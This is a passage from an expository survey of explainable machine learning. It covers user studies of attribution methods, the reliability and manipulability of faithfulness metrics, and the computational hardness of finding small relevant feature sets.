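In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted shortcut. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts, and a control group saw only predictions.

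Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while the control group gave both a 4. The maps may have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. Warning participants did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating of the faulty model. Only TCAV, a method that tests whether a model uses a concept chosen by the user, led warned participants to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

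The medians are coarse. In the control group, for example, warned participants rated the faulty model above the sound one, 4 to 3, which is hard to explain except as noise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, but its evidence is an automatic test, which cannot show that a person would notice them.

### Making better decisions at work

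*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied three professional fraud analysts doing their usual task. A retailer's model approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review the rest. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. Two conditions showed fake explanations, made of random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the purchase time. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the researchers' settings, blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80 and allowing a fraudulent one costs $300, including long-term effects.

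| Analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree models) | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
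| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The model score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations did not significantly change accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed decisions. The fake explanations had much the same effects as the real ones.

In an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and retailer, explanations improved accuracy. That experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, whereas only 15% of the purchases that analysts review are fraudulent. At that rate, approving every purchase would be correct 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue. They caught only 39% of the fraud, compared with 49% for those who saw just the score.

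The seven conditions also came in a fixed order, which weakens the comparison of speeds. TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the fake ones were the last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. Three people are also too few to represent the profession. Even so, the experiment could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues also review a study of anaesthetists by Lundberg and colleagues that could not separate the effect of explanations from that of predictions, because it compared doctors who had both with doctors who had neither. The predictions alone may have produced the improvement seen with SHAP explanations.

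### Satisfaction and confidence

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than measuring what they do with it, but the answers can be misleading. The fraud analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the model score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME did not improve their decisions. They noticed that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information lower, but this did not change their performance.

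HIVE's participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning their results. They said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate, depending on the stakes. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the explanation were related to prediction accuracy only in the group with perfect heat maps, so people with faulty explanations could not reliably report that the explanations had not helped them.

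*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) says that people differ greatly when they rate vague qualities numerically, and criticises HIVE for requesting such ratings. Such ratings remain common. For example, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured usability and satisfaction with 20 participants, all of whom saw explanations, either one at a time or together. That design can help improve an interface, but it cannot show that the explanations helped anyone understand a model.

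### What practitioners do when methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and the signs of their attributions. All but one said that attribution values were not comparable across methods.

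In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts criminal defendants' risk scores. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and input × gradient 7% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Only the second reason is about the particular explanation shown, and it is a judgement of plausibility.

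Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants handled disagreements in their own work. Only 14 people had met the problem and answered the question. Seven had a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested a measure such as faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups when they report that 86% relied on personal rules of thumb or did not know what to do.

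Kaur and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, found that data scientists understood explanation tools poorly and could not use them effectively to debug models.

### How well automatic scores predict human benefit

Automatic scores have so far poorly predicted which explanations help people. Nguyen and colleagues compared participants' accuracy with three scores of how well a heat map matches a box drawn around the object, and found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between similar scores and people's confidence in the model's predictions. These results are unsurprising, since people can often recognise an object even when the heat map locates it badly.

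Colin and colleagues used the deletion test, which is closer to a measure of faithfulness. Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness, and some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. This does not show that faithfulness itself makes an explanation less useful, because there were only six methods and they also differed in complexity and appearance. Baer and colleagues cite a comparison by Kares and colleagues in which the best of three methods depended on whether they were judged by automatic scores, people's performance or people's ratings.

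Performance on simplified tasks can also be an unreliable measure of how much explanations help people. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that how well people predicted a model's output with explanations did not indicate how much those explanations helped them with a real task.

Baer and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that an explanation's accuracy matters to people, because the groups differed only in how accurate their heat maps were. It also suggests that the usual thresholds for success are too low. Participants did little better than guessing when 70% of the marked region was correct. If that region is the same width as the true one, the overlap divided by the total area covered is 0.7/1.3 = 0.54, which is above the 0.5 needed for success on one of the scores that Nguyen and colleagues examined.

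## Checking whether the scores themselves can be trusted

An automatic score that fails to predict which explanations help people could still be a good measure of faithfulness. Nobody can confirm this directly, because that would require knowing the correct attributions. Designers of psychological tests, who face a similar problem, distinguish validity (whether a test measures the right thing) from reliability (whether it gives consistent results). A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly reliable, so reliability does not prove validity. But a score must be reliable to be valid, and an evaluator can check reliability without knowing the correct attributions.

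Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to removal tests. They trained one small network on CIFAR-10, then ran four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They scored each map by removing up to 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and also with a version of faithfulness correlation that replaces one pixel at a time.

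### Consistency from one image to the next

A reliable metric should rank the attribution methods in much the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random rankings would. Suppose the order is A, B, C on one image and A, C, B on another. A's ranks match, while B's and C's each differ by 1, so the average squared difference is 2/3. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ranks is 1.6, so α = 1 − (2/3)/1.6 = 0.58. Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable. With many images, α is close to the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

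The highest α that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, when they removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the mean colour. The edge detector raised this value because it consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, α was 0.37 with the mean colour and 0.13 with random colours. For the single-pixel metric, α never exceeded 0.18.

The average ranking can be right even when α is low. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on average over 1,000 images, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.008 to 0.032, so A is better on average. But if the differences are normally distributed, A beats B on only 54% of the images, so the average is almost no help to a clinician choosing between the two methods' maps for a single scan.

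Tomsett and colleagues also counted it as a sign of reliability if the scores of different methods were correlated across images. This is doubtful, because some images are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are removed, so a high correlation may only show that the score depends more on the image than on the attribution. Their own results suggest this, since for SHAP the drop from removing the most relevant pixels had a correlation of 0.77 with the drop from removing the least relevant. A good map should produce a large drop in the first case and a small one in the second, so SHAP tended to do badly on one test for the images where it did well on the other.

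### Metrics that should agree

The two removal orders also gave roughly opposite rankings of the methods. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best. It gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little information. SHAP and input × gradient did worse than a random order on this test. This seems to be partly because the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat the random order.

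Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration because they used only one network. Larger comparisons followed. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) covered both images and text. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) repeated Tomsett and colleagues' checks on eight datasets. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) added three-dimensional scans and point clouds, for 7,560 combinations in total. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used fewer metrics but varied the network more.

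| Study | Attribution methods | Metrics | Datasets and networks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | at least 6 | 5 | 2 datasets, more than 10 networks | correlations between metrics from −0.59 to 0.58 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 17 | 14 | 8 datasets, one network each | low correlations between most metrics |
| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 20 | 9 datasets, 3 networks each | on images, faithfulness metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings in 44% of cases |
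| Duan and colleagues | 8 | removal test in both orders | 4 datasets, 6 networks, 26 test cases | strong in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and 0 of 9 between removal orders |

Duan and colleagues call agreement strong only if the rank correlation exceeds 0.8. With eight methods, moving one method four places while the others keep their order lowers the correlation to 0.76. Their counts therefore show that rankings often change, but not that they usually reverse.

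The 44% in Klein and colleagues' study is the share of comparisons in which an attribution method's ranks on the 11 faithfulness metrics varied less than random ranks would. Chance alone would give about 10%, so the metrics agree to some extent. But the figure ranged from 100% for Expected Gradients to 0% for occlusion. On images, occlusion ranked third of 17 methods on a test that removes regions and sixteenth on one that removes pixels, though an evaluator might expect the two tests to be interchangeable.

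Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that they are valid either. Klein and colleagues found that their three complexity metrics agreed in every case, but doubted the result. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate Grad-CAM's compact blobs as more complex than scattered dots.

The studies conflict on whether a ranking carries over to new data. Klein and colleagues report that it usually does, as long as the type of data stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues found the opposite. For example, DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that needs more computation, scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics but worse on most images of handwritten digits. Image size may explain part of the conflict, because Gevaert and colleagues saw fewer differences among their three collections of large photographs, but it cannot explain all of it, because Duan and colleagues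 also used large photographs. Klein and colleagues pool scores over several networks and datasets, which probably hides differences that show up in single test cases.

Someone with one model and one dataset has a single test case and should rerun the comparison rather than rely on a published ranking. They may not have to rerun it after every round of training. In Duan and colleagues' example, the rankings hardly changed between the 100th and 200th pass through the training data. Switching to ROAD, the neighbour-averaging test that Rong and colleagues designed for consistency, did not produce strong agreement across networks and datasets in any of the comparisons among four test cases.

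Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranks high on faithfulness and stability. That fits their results for images, where it had the second-best average faithfulness rank. On point clouds it was only joint eighth of 14.

### Telling a real attribution from a random one

Some metrics barely separate a real attribution from noise. When Li and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first on a ResNet-50, a random map scored 0.599 and Grad-CAM scored 0.628 (higher is better). On the symmetric relevance gain, which they report under another name, the random map scored 0.008 and Grad-CAM 0.424. The narrow gap in the first test is consistent with the limit that Blücher and colleagues identified for pixel replacements that quickly destroy the prediction.

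Another metric from Li and colleagues compares a model's attribution with the average attribution over several models, which they use as a proxy for the true attribution. An edge detector would get a perfect score on this metric because it produces the same map for every model.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a more systematic test called MetaQuantus. It makes small changes to the input or the network's weights that leave the predicted class the same, and then disruptive changes that alter it. A good metric should hardly react to the small changes and should give worse scores after the disruptive ones. MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

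- how similar the scores remain after a small change, measured by the p-value of a statistical test
- how different they become after a disruptive change, measured by 1 minus the p-value
- the share of attribution methods that keep their rank after a small change
- the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive change

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on four image datasets. On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation 0.480. The second score is close to what a metric that returned random numbers would get. Such a metric would average 1/2 on both p-value measures and on the last item. With the three attribution methods in this test, it would also keep a method's rank 1/3 of the time, for an overall score of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2)/4 = 0.46. Faithfulness correlation kept ranks 33% to 34% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

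Bhatt and colleagues' entropy measure of complexity has the reverse problem. Small changes left all its rankings the same, but disruptive changes worsened only 12% to 23% of its scores. For the pointing game, the share was even lower, at 3% to 20%, perhaps because a large enough object outline contains the highest attribution wherever it falls.

The disruptive test assumes that a valid faithfulness metric should give attributions lower scores when the network is damaged. This is questionable, because an attribution can describe a damaged network accurately. The test of small changes does not have this problem, so its result is the better reason to distrust faithfulness correlation on large images.

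An evaluator can reduce the part of the noise that comes from sampling. Gevaert and colleagues computed a metric closely related to faithfulness correlation 100 times on each of 256 images. On large photographs, removing random groups of image segments instead of random pixels gave much steadier results, because 100 samples cover the possible groups of segments far better than the possible groups of pixels.

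### Choosing settings that favour a method

If rankings change with the settings, someone who wants a particular winner can look for settings that produce it. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, did this with a removal test, using only settings common in published work. On the MNIST digits, replacing pixels with uniform noise gave layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) a score of 25.19, Kernel SHAP 23.94 and the gradient 20.23, where lower is better. Replacing them with a blur gave the same three methods 19.31, 24.87 and 22.96, which moved LRP from last place to first.

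They then searched 18 combinations of patch size, replacement and normalisation for the one that most favoured each method. On a set of chest X-rays, every method ranked first under at least one combination.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
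| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the area seems to grow with the number of removal steps. Wickstrøm and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, so a lead of 0.4 may be noise, but the swings in LRP's position are much larger. The search does not always succeed, since on ImageNet the gradient ranked first under every choice, though its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 to 0.5.

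Gevaert and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They found correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 between versions of the same metric with different replacements, and advise choosing one replacement instead of testing many. But they correlated scores across images for one attribution method at a time. Such a correlation can be high because some images are fragile under any replacement, even if the ranking of the methods changes. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between scores with mean and random colours, yet the methods ranked differently under the two.

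Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the M methods under every setting in a chosen set A, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averaging:

mean resilience rank = (1/|A|) × Σ_{a in A} rank(a) / M

In the two MNIST settings above, the gradient has ranks 0 and 1, LRP has ranks 2 and 0, and Kernel SHAP has ranks 1 and 2. Averaging each method's ranks and dividing by 3 gives 0.17 for the gradient, 0.33 for LRP and 0.50 for Kernel SHAP, so the gradient is best. Across all 18 settings, LRP is best at 0.22, Kernel SHAP gets 0.37 and the gradient is last at 0.41.

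The evaluator therefore chooses a set of settings instead of a single one, and can still pick a set that favors a particular method. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, that the remedy adds computation, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. Three equally good methods would each average 0.33, and the standard deviations were 0.14 to 0.31, so these results are weak evidence that any one of them is best.

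### Training an explainer on the score

A more direct way to get a high score is to train for it. Møller and colleagues do this openly with Ra-NEM, reasoning that anyone who accepts the insertion curve as a measure of faithfulness should want the attribution that maximises it. Ra-NEM attaches a second network to the classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. For each training image:

1. The second network gives every pixel a value.
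2. The procedure picks a random number k, adds random noise to the values and keeps the k highest pixels.
3. It replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise, chosen at random.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the classifier gives to its original class.

Because k is random, training improves the whole curve rather than one point on it. The Gumbel noise makes the choice of pixels a random sample in which high values are more likely to be picked, and a smooth approximation of the cut-off lets gradients pass through. Training used 10,000 ImageNet images. After training, a single pass through both networks produces an attribution in 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

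On 1,000 other images, Ra-NEM had the highest insertion-minus-deletion score averaged over four classifiers, at 0.494 compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE, so training on a score does not guarantee the best result on it. Møller and colleagues suggest that the second network sometimes predicts the wrong region, whereas most other methods work on each image directly.

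A high score on the training target is expected, so the results on other measures matter more. With Ra-NEM, zeroing 16.8% of an image was enough to change ResNet-50's answer, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. However, this measure is hardly independent, because it is very close to deletion with zeros, which was part of the training.

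Ra-NEM also had the lowest average sensitivity to noise (0.152, with the next best at 0.189), but a map that never changed would get a perfect score on this measure. Its maps had a rank correlation of only 0.051 with those from a randomised classifier. Møller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the second network receives only the classifier's internal activity, which randomisation scrambles. A test with a planted cue would be more informative, because it would show whether Ra-NEM finds evidence the classifier uses or only patterns of pixels that raise its confidence.

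Møller and colleagues also bound the number of curve points that an estimate needs. Let d be the number of features and let the score lie between 0 and 1. If an evaluator draws n points of the curve at random without repetition, then for one image

P( |estimated area − true area| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/d) )

For an image of 50,176 pixels, about 730 points are enough to be within 0.05 of the true area with 95% probability, and 184 are enough for 0.1. Most evaluators use evenly spaced points, which the theorem does not cover. These do better if the curve never changes direction, because the error is then at most 1/n for n points, or 0.05 for 20 points. Real curves can rise and fall, but averaging over many images reduces the error further. The choice of replacement and the variation between images therefore usually matter more than the number of curve points.

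### What to report

An evaluator can guard against most of these problems by following a fixed procedure:

1. **Fix the settings before seeing any scores.** Write down the claim under test, the images, the patch size, the replacements, the stopping point, the normalisation and whether the ranking uses signed values. A pilot study is useful for choosing metrics, as Gevaert and colleagues suggest, but it should use separate images.
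2. **Include control rankings.** Use a random order, an edge detector and random patches about as smooth as the attributions. If a control beats the real methods, suspect the metric before drawing conclusions about the methods.
3. **Vary the replacement and the removal order.** Use at least one replacement that removes a lot of information, and report every combination as well as the average rank.
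4. **Give intervals for differences.** Compare two methods on the same images, resample the images to get a confidence interval, and state the share of images on which each method wins. Repeat any metric that samples randomly, to show how much its result changes by chance.
5. **Report disagreements.** If two metrics or settings give different winners, name both winners and explain which result fits the intended use.
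6. **Disclose shared ingredients.** Say whether a method was trained on the metric or uses the same replacement as the test, and add a test that shares neither.

Software makes much of this easier. The three best-known toolkits do different jobs.

| Toolkit | Main purpose | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | testing attributions | 27 metrics in six groups, by Pereira and colleagues' 2026 count |
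| *OpenXAI* | ready-made benchmarks | datasets, trained models, six attribution methods and eleven metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness at its 2022 release |
| Captum | computing attributions | a wide range of attribution methods for models written in PyTorch |

Quantus suits someone who already has a model and wants to test several properties. OpenXAI suits someone comparing a new method with established ones on shared data. Captum often supplies the attributions that another toolkit scores. Klein and colleagues, for instance, built on both Captum and Quantus. MetaQuantus works alongside Quantus and tests the metrics themselves.

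The same metric can give different rankings under different toolkit defaults. A toolkit's code can also be wrong, as Lee and colleagues found with DeepLIFT. A report should therefore give the toolkit's version and every setting, including the defaults.

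## Why finding the relevant inputs is computationally hard

Removal tests compare attributions with one another and with controls, but they do not define which features are the right ones. Wäldchen and colleagues proposed a definition precise enough to prove theorems about. Hold the features in a set S at their values in the input x, and draw all the others at random. If the model usually still gives the same decision, the features in S account for it. For a classifier Φ with yes-or-no inputs, S is a δ-relevant set if

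P( Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

Here y is a random input in which each feature outside S is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The set of all features always qualifies, so the useful question is how small S can be.

For the loan classifier's approved applicant, who has income, savings and debts, these probabilities are the averages we used to compute the Shapley values: 0.625 with nothing fixed, 0.75 with only income or only savings fixed, 0.25 with only debts fixed, 0.5 with income and debts fixed, and 1 with income and savings fixed. The answer therefore depends on δ.

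| δ | Smallest δ-relevant set |
|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | the empty set |
| above 0.625 and up to 0.75 | income alone, or savings alone |
| above 0.75 | income and savings |

Debts never appear, which fits the view that they did not affect this approval. The second row shows that there can be more than one smallest set.

### Fixing more features can lower the probability

Fixing the applicant's debts lowers the probability from 0.625 to 0.25. When income is already fixed, also fixing debts lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5. Because fixing another feature can lower the probability, a search that adds or removes one feature at a time is not guaranteed to find a small set.

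*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-feature example of how such a search goes wrong. The classifier outputs 0 if exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the probability that the output stays the same is 1 with all three features fixed, 0.5 with any one or two fixed, and 0.625 with none fixed.

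Suppose δ is 0.6, so the empty set is enough. A search that starts with all three features and drops them one by one stops immediately, because removing any single feature lowers the probability to 0.5. Now suppose δ is 0.9, so only the full set qualifies. A search that starts with the empty set and adds features as long as the probability rises also stops immediately, because adding any feature lowers it.

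This cannot happen at δ = 1. If fixing a set of features guarantees the decision, fixing more features still guarantees it. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that it is then enough to try removing each feature once, instead of testing every subset. The result is a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, but it is not always the smallest one. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1, 1, 1), neither feature can be removed from {x₂, x₃}, yet {x₁} is smaller.

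### Choosing a set and checking it

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for every δ in [1/2, 1), deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines two kinds of difficulty.

NP contains the questions for which a proof that the answer is yes is quick to check, though it may be hard to find. PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all possible inputs make a circuit output 1. NP^PP contains the questions that would be in NP if a machine could answer any PP question in a single step. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it, which makes it as hard as any of them.

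Choosing the set is the NP part of the problem, and checking it is the PP part. With 50 features and k = 10, there are about 10 billion possible sets of ten features. For each set, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to fill in the other 40 features.

Checking is the easier difficulty to avoid. It is hard only when the true probability is very close to δ, and few users care whether a probability is 0.900 or 0.899. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance γ. The answer must be "yes" if some set of size k reaches δ, and "no" if every such set stays below δ − γ. In between, either answer will do. An evaluator can then judge a set by sampling. To be right with probability at least 2/3, it is enough to draw

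n = ⌈ 2 ln 3 / γ² ⌉

random fillings. For γ = 0.05 that is 879, however many features the model has. By the same bound, 3,685 samples raise the probability of a correct judgement to 99%.

### No useful approximation

Choosing the set remains hard even with the tolerance, and even if the set may be somewhat larger than the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P = NP would mean that every question whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt.

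For 1,000 features and α = 0.1, the factor is 1000^0.9, or about 500. Returning all 1,000 features is useless as an explanation but is always within a factor of 1,000, so the theorem rules out any guarantee much better than that. The theorem is about how guarantees scale as d grows, so the figure of 500 is only a rough indication.

The proof starts from SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take a formula F with ten variables and build a larger classifier:

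Φ′ = F(z₁, …, z₁₀) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v₁₀₀₀₀)

Each zᵢ is the AND of seven new features. Every feature is 1 in the input we want to explain, so the long AND makes Φ′ true whatever F is.

Suppose some assignment makes F true, and let δ be 0.9. For each variable that is true in that assignment, fix its seven inputs at 1, which takes at most 70 features, and leave everything else random. Each remaining zᵢ is then 1 with probability 1/128, so they are all 0, and F is true, with probability at least 1 − 10/128 ≈ 0.92, which exceeds δ.

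If no assignment makes F true, only the long AND can make Φ′ true, and leaving even one of the AND's inputs random halves the probability. The smallest 0.9-relevant set therefore has 10,000 features. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the smallest size would solve SAT, because it would return at most 7,000 features when F is satisfiable and at least 10,000 when it is not. A longer AND widens the gap between the two cases.

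Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, states a version of the result that also allows a large loss of quality. For 1,024 features and ε = 0.1, it is hard to distinguish a case where two features are enough to keep the decision with probability 0.9 from one where no set of fewer than 1,022 features keeps it with probability even 0.1.

### The reduction from E-MAJ-SAT

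The proof of NP^PP-completeness starts from a different problem, E-MAJ-SAT. Given a Boolean function and a number k, the task is to decide whether some setting of the first k variables makes the function true for a majority of settings of the rest. Wäldchen and colleagues translate this into a question about relevant sets in three steps:

1. In E-MAJ-SAT we may set a variable to 0 or 1, but an explanation can only fix a feature at the value it already has. The translation therefore gives each of the k variables two copies, one equal to 0 in the input and one equal to 1. Fixing a copy stands for choosing its value. Whenever the two copies of a variable disagree, the output becomes a coin toss, which doesn't help either side of the majority.
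2. E-MAJ-SAT requires a probability above 1/2, while relevance requires at least δ. Joining the function by OR to another function of fresh inputs, which is true with a carefully chosen probability, moves the threshold to δ.
3. An explanation may use any feature, but here it should choose only among the copies. The translation gives each copy a partner and adds a condition that is certain to hold only if the set contains the copy or its partner. Otherwise it holds with probability 3/4. Neglecting three conditions would leave a probability of at most (3/4)³ = 0.42, which is below δ, so the set must spend nearly all its features on them.

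The function u OR r with k = 1 illustrates the first step. Setting u = 1 makes the function true for certain. In the translated version, we fix the copy of u that equals 1, and the other copy matches it half the time. The output is then true with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, which is a majority. Fixing the copy that equals 0 instead gives exactly 0.5, which is not a majority.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

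The theorems apply to neural networks because a network can compute anything a Boolean circuit can. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find small relevant sets for every network.

But the proofs use networks constructed to encode logic problems, which differ from networks trained for practical tasks such as image recognition. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case and that people routinely solve many problems that are NP-hard in general. A particular trained network may well have small relevant sets that a simple search can find. The theorems imply only that a guarantee for such a search must rely on some special property of the network, the inputs or the definition.

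*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes a positive result by Blanc and colleagues for inputs drawn uniformly at random. If a shallow decision tree agrees with the model on most inputs, the features on the input's path through that tree are, with high probability, a small relevant set for the model. This works even if one can only query the model, but it gives no guarantee for a particular input, such as that of an applicant who asks for an explanation.

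The theorems also assume that the other features are independent and uniformly random. For photographs, that means filling most of the image with noise, so the definition also has the problem of off-distribution inputs. A more realistic distribution would make the definition more meaningful, but not necessarily easier to use. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) draws the random values from a data set. It proves that, for neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set within a bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the data set contains a single point. A single point requires no averaging, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing the set.

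Bassan and colleagues define a global version of the problem, which averages over inputs instead of explaining one. Both x and y are random, and S must preserve the decision with an average probability of at least δ. They proved that fixing more features never lowers this average. So, unlike in the single-input case, removing features one at a time ends with a set in which every feature is needed. For a fixed data set, this takes polynomial time for any model that can be evaluated in polynomial time.

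The global version shows a bank what its model generally relies on, but it doesn't give an applicant the reasons for one decision. For the loan classifier, the average is 0.53 with nothing fixed, 0.56 with income or savings fixed, and 0.81 with debts fixed. Debts are therefore the most informative single feature across all applicants, yet they appear in none of the smallest sets for the approved applicant.

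### Models for which the task is easier

Checking is easy for decision trees. We can write the loan classifier as a tree that first tests debts and approves if there are none, then tests income, then savings. If we fix income at 1, two paths lead to approval. One is taken when there are no debts (x₃ = 0), which has probability 1/2, and the other when there are debts and savings (x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 1), which has probability 1/4. The sum is 0.75, as before. A tree has one path per leaf, so adding up the path probabilities is quick even for a large tree.

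Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied nine tasks, including counting the inputs that belong to a class. All nine take polynomial time for decision trees, but unless P = NP, none of them does for random forests, boosted trees, decision lists or Boolean neural networks.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) showed that the problem falls from NP^PP to NP for decision trees, because a candidate set can be checked efficiently. Arenas and colleagues proved that finding the smallest δ-relevant set for a tree is still hard, with no polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed δ above 0 unless P = NP. Kozachinskiy then extended the inapproximability result to trees, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. People often recommend decision trees because they are easy to interpret,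 but even for a tree there is no quick way to find the shortest explanation of this kind.

Some restrictions make the task feasible. The table also covers the weaker goal of finding a set with no proper subset that reaches δ.

| Model | Smallest δ-relevant set | Set with no smaller qualifying subset |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard in general, polynomial at δ = 1 |
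| Decision tree with little overlap between branches | polynomial | polynomial |
| Monotone model with easy counting | NP-hard at δ = 1 | polynomial |

Arenas and colleagues measure overlap by counting, for each node of the tree, the features that appear both below it and elsewhere in the tree. If this count never exceeds a small constant, an algorithm can solve the problem for each branch almost separately and combine the results. In the loan tree each feature appears once, so the count is zero.

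A model is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no". The loan classifier is monotone if we record "no debts" instead of "debts". That is why removing features one at a time works for this classifier, even though the method failed on the other three-feature example. Koriche and colleagues say the main positive result so far is for linear models, where in 2025 Subercaseaux and colleagues found a polynomial-time approximation for a relaxed version of the problem.

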